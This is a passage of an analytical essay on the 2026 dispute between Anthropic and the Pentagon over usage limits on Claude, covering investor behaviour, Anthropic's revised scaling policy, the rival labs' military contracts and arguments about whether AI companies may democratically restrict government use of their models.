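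Even before its listing, Anthropic didn't fully control who owned its shares. The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had held roughly 8% of the company, and its administrators sold the stake in 2024 for a reported $884 million. An investment company owned by Abu Dhabi bought the largest part. Since the listing, any state's fund can buy Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq, though its votes would have almost no effect because the founders hold 50.1%.

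Other developers have similar investors. MGX has invested in OpenAI and is one of the partners expected to share the cost of its Stargate data centres. Sovereign funds from Qatar and Oman bought into Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI. Google and Meta, which can pay for AI out of advertising profits, are probably the large American developers least exposed to sovereign funds.

The US government has begun buying shares too. In August 2025 it agreed to take 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel had already been awarded as grants. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The government took no board seat and promised, with some exceptions, to vote with Intel's board. In July 2025 the Pentagon had agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earths producer, and guaranteed a minimum price for its output.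 The government thus became both an investor in and a customer of MP Materials, and at Intel it turned grants into ownership. An AI lab that refused contracts but accepted a grant, or needed a permit, might later get a similar proposal.

### How Anthropic's investors behaved during the dispute

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic and supply it with cloud computing. They also share a Pentagon cloud contract with Oracle, worth up to $9 billion. Any of the three could have lost government business by continuing to support Anthropic, especially while Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with the company was in force.

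Amazon, Google and Microsoft mostly stood by Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. All three said that customers outside the Pentagon could keep using Claude through their services, and Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. Investors were more worried in private. Reuters reported in early March that Amodei had discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that some investors were pushing to calm things down. Some also reached out to their contacts in the Trump administration. No major investor publicly told Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms.

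Amazon invested in Anthropic again in May, and Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought shares in November, eight weeks after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company. They had good commercial reasons to invest, since Anthropic's growth was raising the value of their stakes and filling their data centres. The episode partly supports the case for private money, because investors with tens of billions at stake wanted the company to survive the government's sanctions more than they wanted it to give in.

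But investors never had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon as customers, because Judge Lin blocked Hegseth's ban. If Amazon had had to choose, it might have asked Anthropic to sign. Anthropic's lost Pentagon sales also cost investors little.

### The pledge to pause

While Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon, it gave up a different promise, to pause if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. The promise was part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, which set out the safeguards the company needed before it could train or release more capable models. Since October 2024, a footnote had already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached the same danger level without equivalent protection.

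Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. It replaced the general pledge to pause with a narrower one. Anthropic would consider delaying a model if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Without such a lead, it no longer promised to stop. The policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals, which the company treats as nonbinding targets to be graded on in public.

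One reason Anthropic gave was that the science of testing models was murkier than it had expected, so it often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also said that governments had not followed with rules for everyone, and that one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards planned for the most capable models, such as security strong enough to resist a determined state. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, argued that stopping while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone, because the least careful developers would then set the pace.

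Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought the new reports were useful but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no point at which anyone had to stop. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the broader criticism that fundraising and competition drive the company's decisions more than its formal safety rules do.

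Kaplan's argument is reasonable, since a pause by one lab might do little for safety. But that was equally true in 2023, when the pledge attracted employees and supporters who took it as evidence that Anthropic was different. The pledge became less attractive as it came closer to applying. Outsiders can fairly ask whether Anthropic would keep its other limits once they came close to applying.

There is no public evidence that an investor asked for the change. Anthropic had closed its $30 billion round twelve days earlier, so it did not urgently need cash. Investors' influence was probably indirect. They fund several developers at once and put the most money into whichever seems to be ahead, so a lab that stops alone risks losing its customers and, soon after, its financing. A government contract would have done little to raise or lower that risk.

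Refusing the Pentagon put only part of Anthropic's revenue at risk. The other decision that week, over a pledge to pause, carried a much greater risk. Honouring the pledge could have left Anthropic behind the leading developers, and its valuation and ability to pay its suppliers depend on being among them.

At the opening bell in November, Amodei said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. Read literally, this is close to the promise the company dropped in February. Mowshowitz, however, read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow its work only as part of an industry-wide effort. Investors can hold a company to its prospectus in court, while a speech at a stock exchange gives safety advocates much less to rely on.

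## Whether selling to the government gives a safety-minded lab influence

Private investors can't give a lab a say in how governments use AI, but supporters of government work argue that a contract can, which they call having a seat at the table. They say governments will use the most advanced AI whether or not a particular company sells it to them, and that if a careful company refuses, a less careful rival will get the work. They also argue that a careful supplier makes government use safer, and that officials listen to the companies they work with when writing policy.

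OpenAI made roughly this case when it signed with the Pentagon in February 2026. It argued that the US military needs strong models because its potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems, and that a good future requires "real and deep collaboration" between the government and the labs. This argument could be only partly right, because the military might well use AI anyway but ignore its supplier's advice.

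### Whether the military can do without a particular lab

The evidence is strongest for the claim that governments will use AI whether or not a particular lab sells it to them. When ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform in February 2026, the other leading developers' models were already on it, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and 3 million military and civilian staff used the platform. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic, to use their AI on classified networks, Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Even if every large developer refused, the department could still use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, notes that the department had already deployed dozens of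 them.

Schneier and Sanders also consider the top models nearly interchangeable, because users prefer the best one to its closest competitors only about six times out of ten. That figure comes from ordinary users, and replacing a model on a classified network is much harder. Claude supplied the language features of the Maven Smart System, the military's main software for finding and choosing targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Emil Michael admitted that he couldn't easily "just turn on a few other models" in Claude's place.

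So a lab that refuses can delay the military's use of AI or make it worse for a while, but it can't prevent it.

### What a careful supplier can change

A careful supplier has some advantages over an outsider, because it can test a model on the military's own tasks, tell officers where it is unreliable and fix mistakes. Before signing its Pentagon deal, OpenAI wanted researchers with security clearances to track how the military used its models and advise officials on the risks, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). People without clearances could give only general warnings.

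How much of this a supplier can do depends on its terms, and Google seems to have accepted poor ones in April 2026. Its agreement lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that Google has to remove any safeguards that block something lawful the government wants to do. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left Google's AI unit, Google DeepMind, in October, told the BBC that Google appears to have no right to veto military uses and little visibility into them. A supplier in that position provides a good model but can do little to ensure that it is used carefully.

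Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* quotes a more general objection from Dario Amodei, that a model cannot determine whether a human will check its output or whether the data it is analysing describe Americans or foreigners. He called relying on technical safeguards against surveillance and autonomous weapons "safety theatre". Amodei runs a competitor of OpenAI, but his point holds for any model that is given information about only part of a larger operation. It is weaker where a lab's staff can see the rest.

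The government may also want a less careful supplier. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, according to records The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the phrase wasn't in the version it signed. If that is right, OpenAI got a term removed by negotiating, which slightly supports the idea that selling to the government gives a lab influence.

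Some dangerous uses of AI don't break any of a lab's rules. An official quoted by CSIS said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from software that recognises objects in images. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the BBC that when AI selects hundreds of targets in a short time, a human operator can hardly check them for errors. A human would still approve every strike, so neither of Anthropic's red lines would apply. The supplier could advise the military to slow down, but the military bought the system for its speed.

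There is no public case of a lab's advice changing a military decision, though there could be secret ones. But when an Anthropic executive asked about the operation in Venezuela, the department treated the question as a reason for distrust.

### Project Maven after Google left

The claim that a less careful rival will take the work is easier to check, because Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract in 2018. Almost 4,000 of its employees had signed a petition against helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*. Google then issued a set of AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on any surveillance that breached international norms.

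Other companies soon did similar work. Microsoft started in 2019 and received $30 million, and Amazon started in 2020 and received $20 million, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Amazon and Microsoft picked up $50m in US military drone surveillance contracts*. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) named Palantir as Google's successor. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who found the Microsoft and Amazon contracts, thinks it is questionable to say that any one company took over, since several shared the work and public records don't show what Amazon and Microsoft did later. Poulson (2023), *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, traces a $91.2 million Palantir contract that ran from September 2020 to November 2022. By May 2023 the Pentagon considered Palantir the only suitable supplier of the Maven Smart System.

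Google's departure did not stop Maven or obviously slow it down, and the programme has since grown substantially. Palantir's contract ceiling for Maven passed $1 billion in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that the system now has about 80,000 users, assuming Palantir's claims about its growth are correct.

It is less clear that the work went to less careful companies. Palantir had fewer reservations about military work than Google's employees did, but nobody has compared how the suppliers tested their systems or handled errors. Google hadn't published its weapons pledge when it took the contract. It wrote the pledge because its staff objected, and might never have done so if it had quietly kept the contract.

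The pledge lasted less than seven years. In 2023 Poulson reported that Google had won a small contract to sell the Pentagon and the Army National Guard AI for processing aerial imagery. In February 2025 the company removed the pledge, and its 2026 agreement followed. Around 600 employees signed a letter against that agreement when news of it leaked, and the number of signatories later reached about a thousand, but management went ahead. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said that layoffs have weakened tech workers and that Google made organising harder by closing many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018.

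Maven, the targeting system that Google's employees had not wanted to work on, did eventually get a careful supplier. Claude became part of it through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Anthropic's contract included its red lines, so for a time it could be a supplier and still limit how Claude was used. It lost that position when it refused to give up those limits.

### OpenAI's agreement hours after the exclusion

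On 27 February 2026, the day of the Pentagon's deadline, Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shared Anthropic's red lines. Hours after the government excluded Anthropic, he announced OpenAI's own agreement. He had been negotiating it while publicly backing those limits, according to The Atlantic, as relayed in Hvylya's *Nearly 100 OpenAI employees back Anthropic's red lines*. By early May, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar language on lawful use, according to Nolan's article.

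One company's refusal therefore couldn't keep a leading model from the government. But the speed of the replacement doesn't show that Anthropic gave up influence it could have kept. The Pentagon was no longer offering a contract with the red lines in it, so Anthropic could only accept all lawful uses or leave. The fair comparison is between Claude under those terms and ChatGPT under OpenAI's. OpenAI had some technical controls of its own, and Anthropic might have negotiated similar ones, so it isn't obvious that replacing Anthropic with OpenAI made the military's use of AI less safe.

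Anthropic's refusal may even have helped OpenAI get better terms. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026) that the government accepted conditions for ending the contract from OpenAI that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic. Bargaining theory would predict something like this, because with Anthropic gone, the department had a worse fallback if OpenAI also walked away.

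Google signed about two months later, after OpenAI and xAI had already agreed, and got weaker restrictions. Under its agreement, the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called the agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence, though OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract.

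The order fits the theory, but Google may simply have asked for less. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), former research scientist Alex Turner describes trying to stop the deal. He sent Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, a 25-page proposal with contract wording and oversight measures, and Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. Turner says that nobody acted on it and that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't sign. This is one participant's account, written after he resigned, but if it is accurate, Google had a counteroffer and didn't use it.

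### What a refusal can achieve indirectly

Supporters of refusing reply that a refusal can work even if another company takes the contract. It can raise the buyer's costs, inform the public, affect where talented people want to work and encourage other companies to take the same position. The events of 2026 provide some evidence on each of these effects.

Anthropic's refusal forced the Pentagon to move its work to other models. But the department resolved never to depend on one supplier again, so the next lab to refuse will have less bargaining power than Anthropic did.

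The clearest effect was on OpenAI's contract. The deal led to a boycott of ChatGPT and protests from OpenAI's own staff, and Altman apologised for how "sloppy and opportunistic" it had been. Within three days of announcing it, OpenAI added wording on surveillance that covers data bought from brokers, which addressed, at least on paper, a problem Anthropic had raised publicly. OpenAI might have tightened the wording anyway, but the timing suggests that the comparison with Anthropic embarrassed it.

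Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which almost twice as many Americans wanted AI companies to be able to limit what the military does with their models as wanted to leave it to the military. The poll shows that Anthropic's position was popular, but not that its refusal changed anyone's mind.

Several people left rival companies. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal, according to Fortune (2026). In June, a Google director resigned over the company's military contracts, according to Collins (2026), *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Turner left that month, and Kirsch and the research engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October. Liguori told The Intercept that she couldn't stay at a company whose technology makes it easier "to escalate the brutality of war", according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract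 resignations*. These departures are few for companies of this size, and there's little public evidence that those who left joined Anthropic.

Turner guessed that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but would listen if ten people it couldn't easily replace were ready to leave. So he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support killer robots. Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean, and Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Google made its deal anyway. Dean had left by August, but there is no public information that he left because of the deal.

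Some DeepMind staff in Britain are now trying to unionise. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), on 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 employees would qualify for membership. Management would find a recognised union harder to ignore than an open letter, though nobody knows yet whether the union could bargain over military contracts.

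The evidence that one refusal encourages others is mixed. After Google left Maven, Kairos and Affectiva said they would avoid such work too. In 2026, many employees wanted their companies to follow Anthropic. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reports that an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" started with nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the total grew to nearly a thousand. Workers at Amazon and Microsoft circulated similar letters, but no other leading developer refused the Pentagon's terms.

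The companies were more willing to defend Anthropic against punishment. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be designated a supply chain risk, Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and employees of Google and OpenAI filed another in a personal capacity. Wiblin estimated in March that "something like 90% of the tech industry" opposed this use of the designation, without saying how he arrived at the number. OpenAI and Microsoft opposed the blacklisting but also sold the government what Anthropic had refused to sell.

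The industry's support could still help the next company that refuses, even though Anthropic has so far won only one of its two lawsuits. So the industry did more to protect a company's right to refuse than to protect the limits Anthropic refused to drop.

### Why the companies didn't refuse together

The employees behind the open letter thought the Pentagon was dividing the companies through "fear that the other will give in" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They hoped the companies could hold out together if everyone knew where the others stood. Game theorists call this kind of situation a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

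In this example with invented numbers, companies A and B can each hold to their limits or sign without them. The government's work is worth 6 in total, and they split it if both supply it. If both hold, the government accepts the limits, and each company values that at 2. A company that holds while the other signs gets no work and loses 2 to retaliation. The table lists A's result before B's.

| | B holds | B signs |
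|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 5, 5 | −2, 6 |
| **A signs** | 6, −2 | 3, 3 |

If A expects B to hold, A gets 5 by holding and 6 by signing. If A expects B to sign, A gets −2 by holding and 3 by signing. Signing is better for A in either case, and B can reason the same way. Both sign and get 3 each, although each would have gotten 5 if both had held.

Knowing the other company's intentions doesn't help here, because if A learns that B is certain to hold, A can safely sign and get all the work. The letter's remedy works only if the companies care more about the limits. Suppose each values them at 4 instead of 2, so that holding together gives each 7. A company that trusts the other to hold now prefers to hold too, and signs only if it fears the other will sign. Public promises can then make a difference if people believe them. Altman's statement about sharing Anthropic's red lines can't have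 reassured many people once OpenAI had signed, though he would say that OpenAI kept the same limits by other means.

The example also assumes that the government gives in to a joint refusal. It might with only two suppliers, but by May eight companies had signed, and any one of them could have broken a joint refusal. The Pentagon could also have used open-weight models instead, with some loss of quality.

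Competitors that agree not to sell also risk breaking antitrust law. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised their fees. AI companies would be objecting to how the government uses their products rather than to the price, so a court might treat their case differently. Their lawyers would probably still advise each company to publish its limits separately.

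OpenAI tried something easier than a joint refusal by asking the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab and to try to settle with Anthropic. If every company can get the same safeguards, no company loses work by insisting on them. But Google's later agreement appears weaker than OpenAI's, and the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk three days after OpenAI published its request.

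Even people with no contract to lose found it hard to act together. Turner attended a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris two days before the Pentagon's deadline. He says the audience voted almost unanimously, by a show of hands, for a statement supporting Anthropic's right to do business, and the organisers promised to poll the members. He says neither the poll nor the statement ever came.

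### Influence over law and safety policy

Influence over one deployment gives a lab a say in which tasks its model does and which safeguards apply to it. That influence usually ends with the contract, and it doesn't affect how the customer uses other companies' models. Influence over law and policy can outlast a contract and affect every supplier. A lab founded to reduce the risks of AI should care more about influencing law and policy, because most of the AI that governments use will come from other companies.

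A contract can help a lab influence policy. After signing, OpenAI expected to join a Pentagon working group with other leading labs, cloud companies and officials. Suppliers also learn how the military uses AI, which makes their advice more credible. But OpenAI's first requests to the Pentagon had mixed results. It got the extra wording on surveillance in its own contract but failed to prevent the designation of Anthropic, which was a policy question for the whole industry.

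Anthropic kept its access to senior officials after losing the Pentagon's business. In May, Michael told CNBC that the whole government was treating Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, as "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker. Trump hosted Amodei for dinner in September. On 27 October Anthropic announced a wider agreement with GSA that gave federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount on Claude, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). Anthropic says that about 500 government organisations use Claude.

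Officials seem to have wanted to talk to Anthropic because of what its models can do, whether or not it had a defence contract. But Anthropic still sells to civilian agencies, so this is only partial evidence that a lab declining all government work would have the same access. A dinner with the president also does not show that he took any advice.

A company can also hire people who know how the government works. OpenAI's lead for national security strategy, Caroline Zier, was deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In November OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had just left as secretary of the army. Vipers' *OpenAI hires former army secretary Dan Driscoll to cybersecurity role* describes the hire as part of an effort to win government contracts and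 shape policy. These aims can conflict, because a company that wants more military work has a reason not to push for laws its customer dislikes. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, but in late November Broadband Breakfast was still asking which uses it meant.

A lab without a defence contract can publish its own tests, testify to Congress, support or oppose bills and file court briefs. But it can't easily learn how models fail in classified work. An engineer with a clearance who saw a model repeatedly misidentify targets could warn the Pentagon, and perhaps a congressional committee in a closed session, but couldn't tell the public.

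## Who should set the limits on what governments do with AI

Anyone who wants AI labs to influence how governments use their models has to answer the objection that a private company has no right to that influence. Pentagon officials and several people in the technology industry raised it with Anthropic in early 2026.

While the Pentagon was still reviewing its relationship with Anthropic, its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told reporters that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write regulations, so no company should set policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*). In a post on 27 February, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" (Deseret News, 2026). Palmer Luckey, the founder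 of Anduril, said that defence companies that go beyond the law in choosing whom to work with want a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). Even Sam Altman, who opposed the designation of Anthropic, wrote that unelected company leaders shouldn't have as much power as an elected government (reproduced in Slashdot, *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*).

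Their argument has four premises:

1. In a democracy, elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the state uses force and surveillance.
2. The law contains the limits that the public's representatives have chosen.
3. A company that forbids a lawful use takes part of the decision away from those representatives.
4. Nobody elected the company's managers, and voters can't remove them.

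The conclusion is that a company supplying the government should permit every lawful use.

Anthropic doesn't dispute that elected leaders should command the armed forces. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman, he answered "No one. Honestly, no one", according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic and the department disagree about whether a company's refusal takes a decision away from the government, and whether existing law settles what the government may do with AI.

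### Withholding a service and overriding a decision

Congress can ban a surveillance programme for every agency and supplier, but a single supplier usually can't veto one. If Anthropic declines to help, the programme is still legal, and the agency can hire another company or write the software itself. Anthropic accepted that the department could "look for a more permissive AI vendor", according to Judge Lin's remarks in MeriTalk.

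Wiblin thinks Luckey's appeal to democracy conflates two ideas. Democracy requires that voters choose their leaders and that those leaders decide on national security, but it doesn't require every citizen or company to supply whatever the leaders want on whatever terms they set. OpenAI applies the same principle to its own staff. Its head of national security partnerships said the company wouldn't ask employees to support Pentagon projects if they didn't want to. An engineer who opts out isn't overruling the president, and a company that opts out is making the same kind of choice, though its choice has more effect because it is harder to replace.

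Wiblin's principle has exceptions. Democracies have conscripted soldiers, and the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies fill defence orders. But Congress passed those laws, and a company can challenge an order in court. A government that badly needs a product can therefore compel a sale openly under such a law, as Hegseth threatened to do but didn't.

Luckey's objection is stricter than Michael's. Michael complained about a company that sells to the Pentagon and then restricts the product, so his objection leaves companies free not to sell at all. Luckey said the government should decide whom he can and cannot sell to. US law forbids many sales through export controls and sanctions, but it rarely requires a company to sell. If Luckey's rule makes it undemocratic to turn away the Pentagon, it should also make it undemocratic for Anthropic to be tougher on China than the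 law demands. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, only some of which the Pentagon had listed as Chinese military companies.

Luckey cited as an example Google's exit from Project Maven, which he thought would have given executives "more foreign policy power than the president". But the programme grew without Google, so the company's executives had less power than that.

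The Pentagon also said, through its spokesman Sean Parnell, that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous operations, the two uses Anthropic forbade, Breaking Defense reports. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that, to its knowledge, these two exceptions had never affected a government mission. If both statements are true, the department was defending its right to decide rather than any decision it had made. That right still matters, since a future secretary might face a war in which autonomous weapons seemed necessary. But a future secretary might also be unscrupulous, which is why Wiblin thinks a far-sighted secretary would welcome some limits in the contract.

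### Whether a condition intrudes more than a refusal

Selling AI with conditions on its use leaves a government more options than refusing to sell it. Anthropic offered Claude for every lawful use except two. The department could have used it for planning and intelligence analysis and bought another product for the rest, or it could have turned down the offer and been no worse off than if Anthropic had refused to sell.

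But unlike a plain refusal, a condition can involve the supplier in decisions after the sale, because someone has to interpret it. In a post quoted in *Anthropic and Alignment*, an essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery, Luckey asked what counts as autonomous and what counts as defensive, giving the example of a carrier group off the coast of a country that considers the United States the aggressor. Wiblin notes Luckey's point that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who is a civilian. Michael asked how a base should respond to a swarm of drones that arrives faster than people can react. A commander would need to know in advance whether a defence built on Claude broke the ban on fully autonomous weapons, and he wouldn't want to get the answer from a company in San Francisco.

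So it matters who interprets the condition, and when. Under the phone-call arrangement Michael described, an executive would have ruled on a live operation, which is close to the veto Hegseth complained about. The arrangement would also be hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner". A limit is much less intrusive if both sides agree on its meaning before signing and take any dispute to court afterwards, because the commander stays in charge in the meantime. Wiblin says Anthropic couldn't have cut the military off suddenly under its existing contract, even if it strongly objected to how the military was using Claude.

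The supplier's reason for a limit also matters, and Amodei had different reasons for his two. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the department to improve the models. An aircraft maker makes a similar judgement when it forbids flying above a certain height. The military may answer that it tests its own weapons and can decide which risks to accept, but the maker knows things about the product that the buyer doesn't. Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. That is a political judgement, so the charge of usurping elected leaders applies to it much more strongly.

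OpenAI also makes such political judgements. Altman said he would switch off OpenAI's models if the government broke the rules, but not because he disagreed with a lawful military decision. Asked about surveillance of foreigners, he said he disliked it but "I don't think this is up to me to decide", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*. Yet he also pledged that OpenAI wouldn't conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because he thinks it violates the Constitution, as Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports. Altman defers to the government on more questions than Amodei does, but he chose which ones, and if Congress legalised mass surveillance and the courts upheld the law, he would be setting his own judgement against theirs, as Amodei does.

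Refusing a government contract outright is therefore easier to defend on democratic grounds than accepting one with conditions, although it gives an elected government less. Refusing is also legally safer, because the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly on the ground that Claude was already in the department's systems.

### What "lawful" leaves open

Michael said the country already had a "robust set of laws about surveillance" that had been through the democratic process. On autonomous weapons, he pointed to the department's own regulations. These regulations are weaker evidence of what the public has chosen, because Congress didn't write them. Congress also didn't vote for the "any lawful use" term, which Hegseth imposed by order.

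Gruber (2026), a technology blogger who shares the worry about corporate power, says that Congress is missing from the dispute. He notes that the administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, though only Congress can legally change its name. Elected politicians also disagreed with one another, so a supplier couldn't have learned what the people's representatives wanted by asking them. On the day of the deadline, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to Hegseth that called the threats against Anthropic a "chilling abuse of government power".

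The gap between lawful and acceptable use is clearest in surveillance. Amodei wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do this for very large numbers of people. He says the practice is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with the technology.

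AI could make it practical for a government to profile every adult, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose an analyst needs a day to build a profile of one person from purchased records. A thousand analysts working 250 days a year could profile 250,000 people, so they would need more than a thousand years to cover the roughly 260 million adults in the United States. If a model could build a profile for 10 cents, the whole job would cost $26 million. The purchases would be legal in both cases. Before AI, people were protected mainly by the amount of work involved, and no legislator had to decide whether the government should be allowed to profile everyone.

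Thompson, who sides with the government on who should decide, accepts this point. He calls AI a "friction solvent" and says that many safeguards people thought they had were just the difficulty of getting around them. So Congress's inaction isn't good evidence that the public approves of bulk analysis. The House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict such purchases in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

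The word "lawful" has another weakness in secret programmes, where it usually means that the government's own lawyers think something is legal. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. USA Today reported in 2006 that the phone company Qwest had refused to take part because it doubted the request was legal, while larger companies cooperated. A secret court approved the collection from 2006. The public learned the details from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme. Thompson, recalling the leaks, writes that one might have hoped phone companies would take a stand like Anthropic's. A company that had promised to support all lawful uses would have had little basis for refusing before 2015.

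None of this gives Anthropic the authority to fill gaps in the law, and Thompson argues that letting an unelected executive decide leads to "an even more despotic future". But a company can hold itself to a stricter standard than the law without imposing that standard on anyone else. For example, the American Medical Association's code of ethics forbids doctors to take part in executions, but states still carry them out.

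### When one supplier's refusal becomes a veto

A company can defend a refusal by saying that it only withholds a service, but this defence gets weaker as the company becomes harder to replace. In February 2026, Anthropic was neither easy nor impossible to replace. Claude was ahead of its rivals in several military applications, such as offensive cyber operations, according to a person familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). xAI had just agreed to put its Grok model on classified systems, but it wasn't clear that Grok could fully replace Claude. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University said that other developers were willing to accept all lawful uses, which limited Anthropic's bargaining power, according to PBS.

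When nearly every supplier refuses, a government can struggle to carry out a lawful policy, as some US states did with lethal injection. From about 2011, drug makers began to bar prisons from using their products in executions, and some states couldn't get the drugs. This is partly why South Carolina carried out no executions between 2011 and 2024. Its legislature eventually added the firing squad and passed a law to keep the names of drug suppliers secret. People who oppose the death penalty may welcome the delay, but private companies held up a policy that elected legislators had chosen.

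The danger grows if suppliers of many state functions do this. Suppose a policy needs ten different services, such as cloud storage, payments and phone lines, and each has a single supplier with a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If two suppliers can provide each service, both have to refuse, and the chance that the policy stalls falls to about 2.5%. This assumes that companies decide independently. If their managers and staff hold similar political views, as they may well in Silicon Valley, the 2.5% figure could be much higher. Governments have addressed this problem by law for some services, for instance by requiring phone companies to serve the public without discrimination.

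Thompson's main argument considers the extreme case of an irreplaceable supplier. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson reasons, a company that controls it is building a power base that could rival the US military, and no government would tolerate that. Thompson concludes that Anthropic must either accept a subservient position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

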